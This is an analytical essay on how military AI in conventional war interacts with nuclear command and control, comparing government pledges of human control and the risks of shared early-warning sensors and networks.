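# AI in conventional war and nuclear command: whether they can be kept apart, and how adversaries may misread who is in control

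## How nuclear and conventional forces are commanded, and what human control means

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. All nine are investing in artificial intelligence (AI) for military use, and just over half have said that people will keep control over any decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Those statements do not cover conventional forces, meaning the ships, aircraft, missiles and troops that fight with non-nuclear arms. In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*).

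In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch. The president decides based on reports from people and machines, in whatever time remains, and some of the satellites and networks that carry those reports also serve conventional forces. Without these connections, the use of software to pick targets in a conventional war would probably matter little to the launch decision.

### From the sensor to the order

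Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the sensors, links, centres and procedures that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. The American version has perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). They include radars, infrared satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, flying command posts and ordinary phone lines. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the standard for NC3 as "always/never", meaning that a launch order from the president must always get through and no weapon may ever go off without one. These demands conflict because every added safeguard against an unauthorised launch can also block an authorised one.

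Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the narrower term. It refers to the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, while NC3 is the means through which that authority works. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes five functions of NC2 from US doctrine:

- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining nuclear forces.
- Planning: writing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons.
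- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and events around the world.
- Decision-making: the assessment, review and consultation over whether to use the weapons.
- Force direction: carrying out the decision, which can mean ending an attack or disabling weapons as well as launching them.

(The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* puts the same five under NC3. Nothing practical hangs on the difference.)

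The president's choice is part of decision-making, and planning begins long before it. Military commands nominate targets, the Defense Intelligence Agency works out how well each would withstand a nuclear explosion, and planners match weapons to aim points. According to the Congressional Research Service, a military aide who stays close to the president carries a briefcase that reportedly holds a book of the resulting war plans. If there is time, the president can ask for a different plan.

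Monitoring is continuous, and the Department of Defense divides the handling of an alarm into four steps. In the first, surveillance, satellites and radars detect an event. Correlation combines their data with other intelligence. In the warning step, the result appears on automated displays, and officers check it by voice with the sensor sites. Assessment is a judgement of how likely an attack is to be under way. For North America, it is based partly on the sensors and partly on the opinion of one officer, the commander of the joint US-Canadian air defence command. To make that judgement safer, the system looks for the same event in two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar.

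The president then joins an emergency conference, hears the assessment and the options, chooses one, proves his identity with codes from a card, and sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces. Missiles from Russian territory take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from a submarine closer to the coast might take half that. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, after allowing for the time needed to detect the attack and carry out a launch.

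So a person decides, but based on information that many other people and a lot of software have put together. Experts disagree about how much of that software is AI. Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly in its NC3 systems. Yet according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarizes a workshop of 30 specialists, AI was already present in parts of the system, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, also find that AI now contributes to many NC3 systems, and assume that it mostly does support work such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. Some of this disagreement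 is probably about what counts as AI. The workshop included older programs that follow fixed rules, such as those that merge early-warning data from several command centres, while Shanahan seems to have newer systems in mind.

Authority to fire is delegated much further in conventional forces than in nuclear ones. Orders also start with the president and pass through the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, but a ship's captain, battery commander or pilot usually has permission to fire within general rules. The president does not approve each target, and could not in a war with thousands of strikes. Automation is most attractive for these delegated decisions, which are numerous and must be made quickly, and a rule about the president's decision does not cover them.

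### Approving, supervising, and leaving the system to act

"Human control" covers several arrangements that differ greatly in practice. With a human in the loop, a system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With no human in either position, the system acts alone once somebody has switched it on. Cortino and Murphy use "autonomous" in this last sense, for operations that need no human input.

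One force can use all of these at once. In a naval group, an officer may have to approve every cruise-missile strike on land. The same ships may carry Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles without a further command, though the crew supervises it and can make it hold fire. The group might also launch a loitering munition like Israel's Harpy, which circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it, with nobody approving the target. The admiral could truthfully say that the group is under human control, but a foreign government would learn very little from that statement.

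The labels also don't show how much the human contributes. A supervisor with two seconds to intervene has little real power to do so, and an officer who approves a list of targets faster than anyone could read it is in the loop only formally. Cortino and Murphy note that the United States, in a reply to a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons, objected to the phrase "human in the loop" because many weapons in common use already involve minimal human interaction. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop found that nuclear policy also lacks an agreed account of what human control means in practice.

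Nuclear forces complicate human control further because a person may make the decision long before the act. Each new British prime minister writes four identical "letters of last resort", one for every missile submarine. If a submarine loses contact with Britain and its commander believes that an overwhelming attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may contain orders to retaliate, hold fire or place the submarine under an ally's command (Euronews, 2017). The prime minister will have made that decision without knowing anything about the war. Russia has Perimeter, a Soviet-built system for getting launch orders through after an attack has killed the leadership. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) concludes that someone must first switch it on and that a person remains in the decision loop even then, despite its reputation as a doomsday machine. A North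 Korean law of September 2022 goes further and provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces, but it is not known whether North Korea has a system that could carry this out.

### How a conventional war can turn nuclear

SIPRI follows the usual division of escalation into three kinds. Deliberate escalation is intended, as when a state losing a conventional war uses one nuclear weapon to force its enemy to stop. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but does not expect the act to cross the other side's threshold. For example, a state might bomb a radar to clear a path for its aircraft, and the radar's owner, who also relies on it for warning of nuclear attack, might conclude that a nuclear attack is coming. Accidental escalation comes from a mistaken or unauthorised act. India's accidental firing of a cruise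 missile into Pakistan in March 2022 was such an act, but Pakistan did not retaliate and the incident did not escalate.

Software makes inadvertent and accidental escalation harder to tell apart. Suppose a program labels a missile launcher as conventional, an officer approves the strike, and the launcher turns out to carry a nuclear weapon. The officer meant to hit the launcher, so the escalation is inadvertent, but it began with the program's mistake. If the weapon had selected the launcher by itself, "accidental" would fit better. The country that lost the launcher cannot see which of these happened, and may well assume that the strike was deliberate in every respect.

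Whether such an incident leads to nuclear use depends a good deal on what each side fears losing by waiting. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by using nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Two states that both keep missile submarines hidden at sea come close to it, because neither could disarm the other with a surprise attack. The submarines give each state a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. For example, a British submarine on patrol could still fire after London had been destroyed.

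Missiles in fixed silos are easier to find and destroy, which is the main reason for launch on warning, a posture that allows a nuclear launch after an attack is detected but before it lands. Critics say the hurry could start a war by mistake, and point out that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders reply that an American president can also choose to wait, and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. This defence is reasonable when tensions are low but weaker during a conventional war, when leaders already expect the worst and are readier to believe an attack is under way.

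### Who can order a launch, and how fast

Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 4,000 of the world's roughly 12,200 nuclear warheads were on missiles or at bases with operational forces in January 2026, and that 2,100 to 2,200 of those were on high alert. Nearly all the warheads on high alert were Russian or American. The table's information on launch authority comes from Lewis and Tertrais's 2019 survey, and its information on readiness comes mainly from Kristensen and Korda.

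| State | Who can order nuclear use | Usual readiness |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President alone | Many missiles on high alert, with an option to launch on warning |
| Russia | President; defence minister and chief of the general staff also have a role | Many missiles on high alert |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | At least one missile submarine always on patrol |
| France | President alone | A small number of warheads on high alert |
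| China | Central Military Commission, under the president | Most warheads in storage, apart from their missiles; launch on warning in development |
| India | Political council under the prime minister | Most warheads probably in storage; perhaps a few on one submarine |
| Pakistan | Committee of ministers and military chiefs, by consensus or majority | No warheads known to be on high alert |
| Israel | Prime minister, probably with the defence minister | Unknown, since Israel does not confirm that it has the weapons |
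| North Korea | Supreme leader | No warheads known to be on high alert |

Lewis and Tertrais sort most of these arrangements into a presidential model, which favours speed, and a parliamentary model, in which several people would in practice take part in the decision even where the law names one. They find little evidence that adversaries regard the parliamentary model as less credible, which weakens the argument that deterrence needs a single decision-maker.

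They also separate the authority to order a launch from the ability to carry it out. An American president need not consult anyone, and no one in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully stop the order, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* But the president cannot fire a missile personally, because officers have to authenticate the order, pass it on and turn the keys. Every nuclear state except North Korea claims to require two people at certain points. At least one American submarine captain has said he would insist on confirmation and a justification if ordered to launch in peacetime. Orders to use conventional weapons rarely pass through so many people.

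China's position is changing fastest. It has long kept its warheads apart from its missiles, but Kristensen and Korda think that it may now have up to 34 warheads deployed with operational forces. The Pentagon assesses that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and repeated that pledge in November 2025. Launching on such an alert is compatible with the pledge on paper, since China would be responding to an attack already in the air, but if the alarm were false, China would be the first to use nuclear weapons.

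### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty at the centre near Moscow that received data from the country's new early-warning satellites. The system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he doubted a real attack would begin with only five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that the ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had in fact set off the satellites' sensors.

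Petrov's case has become the usual model of a human check on a machine, and for good reason. He used knowledge of how wars start and how new equipment behaves, which the satellite system lacked. But he had no power to launch anything, and the officers and politicians above him might have doubted the warning too. He had a single warning to judge, could compare it with radar, and knew exactly what was at stake because the system was built only to detect nuclear attack. An officer who reviews targets in a conventional war may see hundreds of machine recommendations a day, most of them sound, with nothing to mark the one that would affect the other side's nuclear forces.

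## What the promises of human control cover and leave out

Almost none of the promises governments have made about human control of nuclear weapons cover an officer who approves targets in a conventional war. The United States, Britain and France have promised to keep people in control of both nuclear decisions and the information behind them, while China has promised human control of the decisions only. In November 2026 an American cabinet member announced a US-Chinese understanding that seems to cover conventional war too, but he described it in three different ways in one interview.

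### "Informing and executing"

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keep "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that no earlier official strategy document from any of the five formally recognised nuclear powers had gone so far.

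"Informing" extends the promise to the warnings and intelligence the president relies on, and "executing" extends it to the people who pass on and carry out the order. Because the sentence covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it, the promise should apply throughout a nuclear war. But it covers only "critical" actions, and "critical" has no public definition. Nobody could list these actions in advance, because what counts as critical can change with events. A satellite's alert of a missile launch is surely critical. A program that tracks ships in a conventional war usually isn't, but it might become so if an enemy sinks an aircraft carrier and the president asks what is left of the fleet.

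The drafters may not have thought all of this through. Chris McGuire, who worked on the issue in the White House, recalled in the same conversation that in 2021 a national commission on AI had recommended limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. When he proposed a public statement that year, Defense Department staff found the idea strange. In his account, the sentence got into the review almost because they had more important things to argue about.

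McGuire, who was one of the people who pushed for the commitment, also reads it more narrowly than its text. He thinks AI belongs throughout NC3, especially in early warning, and that the president must keep the choice to use the weapons, but he applies this only to the first use. He doubts the commitment would hold once a nuclear war began, when he expects leaders to delegate and AI to make a great many decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use. The posture review makes no such exception, and its statement of the commitment opens with "in all cases".

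France, Britain and the United States made a joint version of this promise in July 2022, in a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, quote its promise to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". "Control and involvement" is looser than "in the loop", since a person who only supervises a system could be said to control it. But "decisions concerning" employment is broader than decisions to start or stop, and could include a choice to hold fire. The working paper also promises procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and weigh their options. That passage doesn't mention AI, but it comes closer than anything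 else in these texts to addressing the worry that software will speed up a war.

The United States included the phrase in its February 2023 draft of a political declaration on military AI, but had removed it by November, when other states could sign. American officials had found in talks with allies that the subject needed "much more discussion". The phrase reappeared in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text from a September 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, and four of them have nuclear weapons: France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States.

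The 2022 sentence was still American policy in November 2024, when the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) described it as current. The Biden administration had repeated it a month earlier in a framework on AI in national security. Its standing under President Trump is less certain, because a posture review sets out the policy of the administration that issues it, and the Trump administration does not appear to have publicly renewed or withdrawn the sentence.

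Congress put a narrower principle into law in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which states as US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement that people take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This policy will stay in force under later presidents unless Congress repeals it. It covers how the decision is carried out but not the information used to make it, which is where military software is spreading.

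### The sentence that China accepted

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, both leaders stressed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the Chinese foreign ministry. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* says the meeting followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks.

That sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not how the decision is informed or carried out, or how a nuclear exchange is ended. A state could let software assess an attack, recommend a response, choose the aim points and transmit the order, and still honour the statement as long as a person chose to fire. This matters for China because it is building the ability to launch on warning. A Chinese leader who approved a launch within minutes, based only on an automated alert, would have fully complied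 with the Lima statement.

GZERO Media described Lima as an agreement. Vaddi, who had worked on the issue in government, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it one. He said only that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts, which is a success by the standards of US-Chinese arms control.

Two months before Lima, China attended the Seoul summit but declined to endorse its blueprint, which contained the wider phrase about informing and executing. The nuclear clause may have had nothing to do with China's refusal, since the blueprint covered many other subjects. The refusal therefore does not establish that Beijing will accept limits on the decision but refuse them on the information behind it.

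### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during an Asia-Pacific economic summit. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his remarks, in which "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI.

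- People should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are three different rules. Under the first, a person would have to take part in every strike that software selects. The second forbids only full autonomy, and only in large actions. The third concerns the start of an operation, so a president who orders a bombing campaign has satisfied it for everything the software does until the campaign ends. In a war like the one against Iran, with AI helping to identify targets from the beginning, the first rule would apply constantly and the third perhaps once.

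The Chinese account doesn't help to choose between them. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is wider than anything Bessent described, because it covers civilian AI, but it is also weaker. Xinhua presents it as Xi's own view of what should happen, separately from the points on which "the two sides agreed", and the passage has no reference to military action. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

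The two accounts are compatible but not identical. After Lima, both governments' accounts contained the same sentence. After Shenzhen, the fullest American account is a television interview with the Treasury secretary, who is outside the military chain of command, and the White House does not appear to have published a text. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

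The wording leaves room for interpretation. "Major" could refer to the size of an action or to its consequences, which often differ where nuclear risk is concerned. Destroying one radar with one missile is a small action, but its consequences could be major if the radar also watches for nuclear attack. "Involved" is weaker than either "control" or "in the loop". On a generous reading, the crew that launches a loitering munition is involved in whatever it later hits. Trump and Xi adopted the term "super intelligence" in September 2026, when they also agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Read literally, the term would exclude the ordinary image-recognition and planning programs that armies use now, but the administration presumably means AI in general.

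Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen as well, and signed a declaration with Trump and Xi the same day. Croucher (2026) goes through it line by line in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. The three leaders repeated the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no date, venue or agenda. Neither the statement nor the promise mentions AI.

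### The states that have promised nothing

Russia has made no pledge comparable to the American or Chinese ones. In May 2024, an American official publicly urged Russia and China to make one, and only China did. Public knowledge of Russian practice, including the role of a person in the Perimeter system, comes mostly from outside analysts and former officers, and Russia could change that practice without breaking a pledge.

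By endorsing the Seoul blueprint, Pakistan made a wider commitment on paper than China has. India did not endorse it. India's political council probably keeps the launch under human control in practice, but Pakistan can't tell from this what software might advise the council. Israel could hardly make a promise about weapons it won't confirm it has, but it could have joined a general text like the blueprint, as more than 60 countries did, and chose not to. North Korea, by contrast, passed a law in 2022 that provides for an automatic strike.

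In late 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on a non-binding resolution about the risks of bringing AI into NC3, which urged nuclear-armed states to keep human control and oversight of those systems. More than 110 states voted in favour, fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia, and over 40 abstained. The votes are an unreliable guide to which governments support human control, because the United States had by then spent three years asking other countries for a promise of this kind. A government may share the aim and still not want the General Assembly to supervise its nuclear forces.

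### What applies to conventional forces

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, is the main American rule on autonomy in conventional weapons. It requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, before development and again before the weapons enter service. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a human in the loop, and the department judges case by case what is "appropriate". The directive also covers only weapon systems, and a headquarters program that recommends targets to officers is not one, even if its recommendations determine what the weapons hit.

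McGuire explained this approach to ChinaTalk. He expects the United States will probably need fully autonomous weapons at some point, so in his view a flat refusal would be militarily unrealistic. He said this is why Washington has opposed a ban and offered its allies other frameworks.

In a 2021 paper on military AI, China said that states should never use the technology "as a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony", and asked each of them to create a mechanism for holding people accountable. The American-led political declaration of 2023, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024, relies on legal reviews and oversight by senior officials. A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 calls on states to respect international law when they use AI for military purposes. Su and colleagues reviewed these and other texts and found that they paid little attention to nuclear weapons, although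 many of the measures could be adapted to cover them.

The table sets the main texts side by side.

| Text | States | What people must control | Does it reach conventional operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Only where they supply information "critical" to such a decision |
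| Joint working paper, 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | The same actions, for any decision concerning nuclear use | As above |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | More than 60, including Pakistan | The same as the joint paper | Yes, through general principles on military AI |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence authorization act, fiscal year 2025 | United States | The carrying out of the president's decision | No |
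| Shenzhen understanding, 2026, as Bessent described it | United States, China | "Major military actions", or else any military decision | Yes, with no agreed text |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | United States | The use of force by autonomous weapons | Yes, for weapons but not for planning software |

Militaries are meanwhile putting most of their AI effort into areas the nuclear texts don't cover. Scharre and Depp (2026) judge in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, behind planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

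### Why a nuclear pledge does not settle the matter

The Arms Control Association's 2024 paper holds that a human in the loop leaves several routes to nuclear war open. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, likewise calls the principle necessary but insufficient. Kimball, who directs the association, objects partly that nobody has agreed on definitions or on who would answer for a breach. There is a deeper objection, which would stand even if every definition were perfect:

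1. A pledge of human control binds the authority to launch nuclear weapons.
2. Leaders decide whether to launch in the light of events and information that come from conventional operations.
3. The pledge does not bind the use of AI in those operations.
4. So a state can keep its pledge in full while its conventional AI makes nuclear war more likely.

The claim that a pledge binds only launch authority fits the Lima statement exactly. It fits the 2022 texts less well, because "informing" covers at least some of what conventional sensors and analysts produce. Suppose an AI system combines data from a satellite that serves both conventional commanders and nuclear warning. If the system's output goes to the president during a nuclear alarm, the 2022 American text requires a person somewhere between the system and the president, which goes beyond launch authority.

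But even the widest wording covers only a country's own nuclear decisions. The American promise is meant to keep an American president from acting on bad information, and it doesn't limit what American forces do to the information that reaches Xi or Putin. If a US strike blinds a Chinese radar, that may be the most important fact Chinese leaders have when they consider a launch, yet no American text treats such a strike as an action that informs a nuclear decision. The same is true in reverse. I think this is the biggest gap in the pledges, and better drafting of "critical" would not close it.

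The link between conventional operations and nuclear decisions is hard to dispute once two nuclear states are fighting. The Arms Control Association points out that conventional forces support nuclear missions, and that the Pentagon's plan to join up its conventional command networks includes connections to NC3 where "appropriate". The link is much weaker for a surprise nuclear attack in peacetime, when there are no conventional operations to misread. It also doesn't show that AI is the problem. Human planners without AI could bomb the wrong radar, and the radar's owner would be just as alarmed. The argument must also show that AI makes such events more frequent, faster or harder to interpret than they would otherwise be, which is a question of fact that the pledges can't settle.

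The nuclear pledges do not bind conventional AI, but other rules do. The law of war applies to every strike, Directive 3000.09 applies to American autonomous weapons, and the Shenzhen understanding may apply to a good deal more. These rules exist to protect civilians, make weapons reliable and keep somebody responsible. A strike can meet all of those standards and still frighten a nuclear-armed enemy. Military staffs presumably check their plans for that danger and may have secret lists of sites to avoid, but secret lists do not reassure the other side.

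A more modest version of the argument still holds. A state can keep its nuclear pledge and follow its public rules on conventional AI while its conventional operations push an adversary towards nuclear use. It is unclear how likely this is and how much AI would be to blame.

### One strike plan

Imagine that the United States and China are at war over Taiwan, and an American command wants to suppress air defences along the Chinese coast. A planning program goes through satellite images and intercepted signals and proposes 40 targets. One is a radar that it labels as air defence. The label is correct, but the radar also passes data to China's missile-warning network. An officer reviews the list in a few minutes, a general approves the plan, and aircraft and loitering munitions carry it out.

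The posture review's sentence, the joint paper with France and Britain, and the nuclear clause of the Seoul blueprint do not apply, because the president is making no decision about nuclear weapons. The 2025 statute protects how a nuclear order is carried out, but no order has been given. The General Assembly's resolution deals with AI inside nuclear command systems, whereas here the attacker is using AI to plan an attack on such a system.

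Directive 3000.09 covers the loitering munitions but not the program that chose the radar. The command complies with the directive if the weapons have passed their reviews and the operators can exercise judgement over them. The law of war permits the strike, since a military radar is a lawful target. The Shenzhen understanding probably applies under any of Bessent's three formulations, and the command satisfies all three because an officer approved the list and a general approved the operation.

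The Lima statement applies only afterwards, in Beijing, where it requires a person to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That person now has a gap in the warning network and cannot know whether the Americans understood what they were hitting.

Whether the 2022 sentence covers a conventional strike can depend on whether the strike is part of a nuclear plan. Vaddi described to ChinaTalk how a loitering conventional weapon, already in the region, might one day destroy a mobile missile launcher for which planners would otherwise reserve a nuclear weapon. If the president approved a nuclear option that included such weapons, their strikes would arguably be part of "executing" a nuclear decision, and the 2022 sentence would require a human in the loop. Vaddi wonders whether a president's blanket approval would be enough to meet that requirement. If a regional commander used the same weapon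 against the same launcher in a conventional campaign, the sentence would not apply, even though China would still lose the launcher.

### The case for a narrow promise

Defenders of the pledges can accept all this and reply that a promise is worth having because it is narrow. People can understand a narrow promise, governments can agree to it, and violations are fairly easy to recognize. North Korea's law on automatic strikes, for example, plainly conflicts with a rule that a person must decide. Clear violations are much harder to name if the rule is that people should be "involved" in "major" actions.

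The diplomatic record partly supports this reply. The United States had to drop its nuclear clause from the 2023 declaration to win allies' support, and China accepted one short sentence after declining a long document. McGuire noted that Beijing is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. The Shenzhen understanding is meant to cover far more but has so far produced no common text. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for a US-Chinese commitment before it existed, call the 2024 statement "a valuable first step" and add that much work remains.

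There is also a military reason to start with the launch decision. Handing it to a machine would gain a state very little, since a president who has ten minutes to decide can still use them, and the possible harm is enormous. In conventional war, speed is a real advantage and commanders want it. A promise to forgo AI in targeting would probably fail, or governments would word it so loosely that it changed nothing.

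This is a good defence of the pledge, but it doesn't answer the argument about conventional AI. The pledge rules out one way for a nuclear war to begin, a machine giving the order, which few governments were ever likely to want. In the Taiwan example, the danger comes from a person in Beijing who is fully in control and has been given good reason to be afraid. Both governments could truthfully say throughout that they were keeping to the Lima statement. Outsiders could not check this, since no state lets another inspect how it would decide to use nuclear weapons.

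## Shared sensors, networks and missiles

Hitting the radar in the Taiwan example was dangerous because the radar served both conventional and nuclear missions, as a lot of real military equipment does. This sharing of weapons, sensors, networks or bases is usually called entanglement. It is as old as nuclear weapons, since the B-29 that bombed Hiroshima began as a conventional bomber. AI adds to the problem because it lets a headquarters attack more shared targets in less time, and it can pass information from a conventional war to the officers who watch for a nuclear one.

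### One satellite with two jobs

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, gave the best-known account of the danger. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, is concerned with command and warning systems more than with weapons, and the vulnerability of American early-warning systems is the main example. For a satellite, the argument goes like this:

1. The satellite warns of nuclear attack, and it also alerts the defences that shoot down conventional missiles in Europe and Asia.
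2. In a conventional war, those defences stop many of the Russian or Chinese missiles aimed at American and allied bases. The attacker now has a good reason to blind the satellite.
3. When it does so, the United States loses part of its warning of nuclear attack.
4. Washington can't tell what the attack was for. The enemy may only want its conventional missiles to get through, or it may be clearing the way for a limited nuclear strike on American territory.

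In a shorter version, *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (2018), Acton calls such an attack "incidental" because the harm to the nuclear system is a side effect. It could make a war worse in three ways. The Americans might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming, which Acton calls misinterpreted warning. They might expect no strike yet, but fear that without their sensors they could not find enemy missiles or guide their own defences if the war later turned nuclear. American strategy includes plans to limit the damage of a nuclear war in this way, so leaders might feel they had to act before the "damage-limitation window" closed. And if the United States were the attacker, Russia or China might take the loss of a warning system as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

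Acton makes the damage-limitation argument even though he doesn't believe the American plans would work. In a preface added after publication, he explains that the United States could not take away Russia's or China's ability to retaliate. But political leaders might not fully understand this, and could be reluctant to give up the option in the middle of a large war.

Acton thinks Washington would be more likely to respond with threats, or with conventional strikes on anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia or China, than with a nuclear launch. Such strikes would still widen a war that both sides might have been trying to keep small.

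The second step is open to dispute. Acton sees strong incentives to attack American early-warning systems. But according to a Carnegie Endowment (2018) analysis, anti-satellite operations would probably spare early-warning satellites as long as the war stayed non-nuclear. Communications satellites are more likely targets in that analysis, but some of them carry orders to missile submarines and bombers.

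The Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement* (2017), a collection of Russian and Chinese views, suggests that Russia might begin the launch sequence for its long-range missiles if it lost its early-warning satellites. As a safeguard, the launch itself would probably wait until radars on the ground had confirmed an attack, or until an enemy had destroyed them. But those radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack American satellites. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, think the United States might strike the radars for that reason in a conventional war.

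### Where nuclear and conventional warning separate

A 2011 US Strategic Command instruction shows how the American system divides the two kinds of warning. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the redacted text, parts of which may be out of date.

The same infrared satellites and main control station in Colorado serve both missions. The station sends its data over two networks. One warns troops in a region of incoming missiles. These missiles arrive quickly, so commanders want immediate warning and accept more false alarms to get it. The other network warns the president and senior commanders of an attack on North America, and its standard is "unambiguous" warning.

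The two missions therefore share the sensor but then use separate networks. A false alarm on the regional network should not automatically spread to the nuclear network, but a technical fault or a cyberattack at the control station could affect both. Officers at the central warning centre also connect the two missions, because they hear regional reports at the same moment as the troops at risk and have to work out whether each launch is real. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a report, but in a crisis or a war the local commander may cut that to one.

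Recognition software would probably be most attractive on the regional network, where seconds matter and some false alarms are tolerable. Its mistakes would then reach officers who also handle nuclear warning, at a time when some of the usual checks might not be operating.

Ground-based radars are also shared, to different degrees. Three upgraded American radars, in Greenland, California and Britain, both warn of attack and supply tracking data to missile defences. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, judged that only the British one, at Fylingdales, was likely to help much against the conventional missiles then in service. An enemy fighting a conventional war therefore had little reason to attack the other two, though longer-range missiles would change that.

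A new weapon can give an existing nuclear sensor a conventional role, even if the sensor itself doesn't change. Early-warning satellites would be the best way to detect the launch of long-range hypersonic gliders, weapons that a rocket releases to glide and manoeuvre towards their target. If the United States fielded non-nuclear gliders, Russian satellites that may so far have had only a nuclear role would gain a conventional one. The United States would then have a new reason to attack them.

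### Joint networks and the Maven question

Nuclear and conventional forces also share places and people. Acton, Li and Zhao point out that some Chinese missile bases are responsible for both nuclear and conventional brigades, and that some American and Russian ports host both nuclear-armed and conventionally armed submarines. According to Shanahan, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and a "staggering" number of other networks and sensors feed, or could feed, into the nuclear enterprise.

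Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's plan to connect its conventional networks, would let a sensor in one service send data to a weapon in another. AI would process the data and offer commanders a list of possible responses. Connecting CJADC2 to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is one of the plan's primary lines of effort, according to the Arms Control Association. According to budget documents quoted in Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), the two systems "must be developed in synchronization", although the Pentagon was still looking for ways to keep them apart.

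"Synchronization" could mean something as minor as compatible standards for both programs' radios, or it could mean that a conventional battle map appears on screens at a nuclear headquarters. Nothing public suggests that launch orders would travel through CJADC2. It is much easier to imagine conventional forces' data reaching nuclear commanders, who need to know where ships, aircraft and missiles are.

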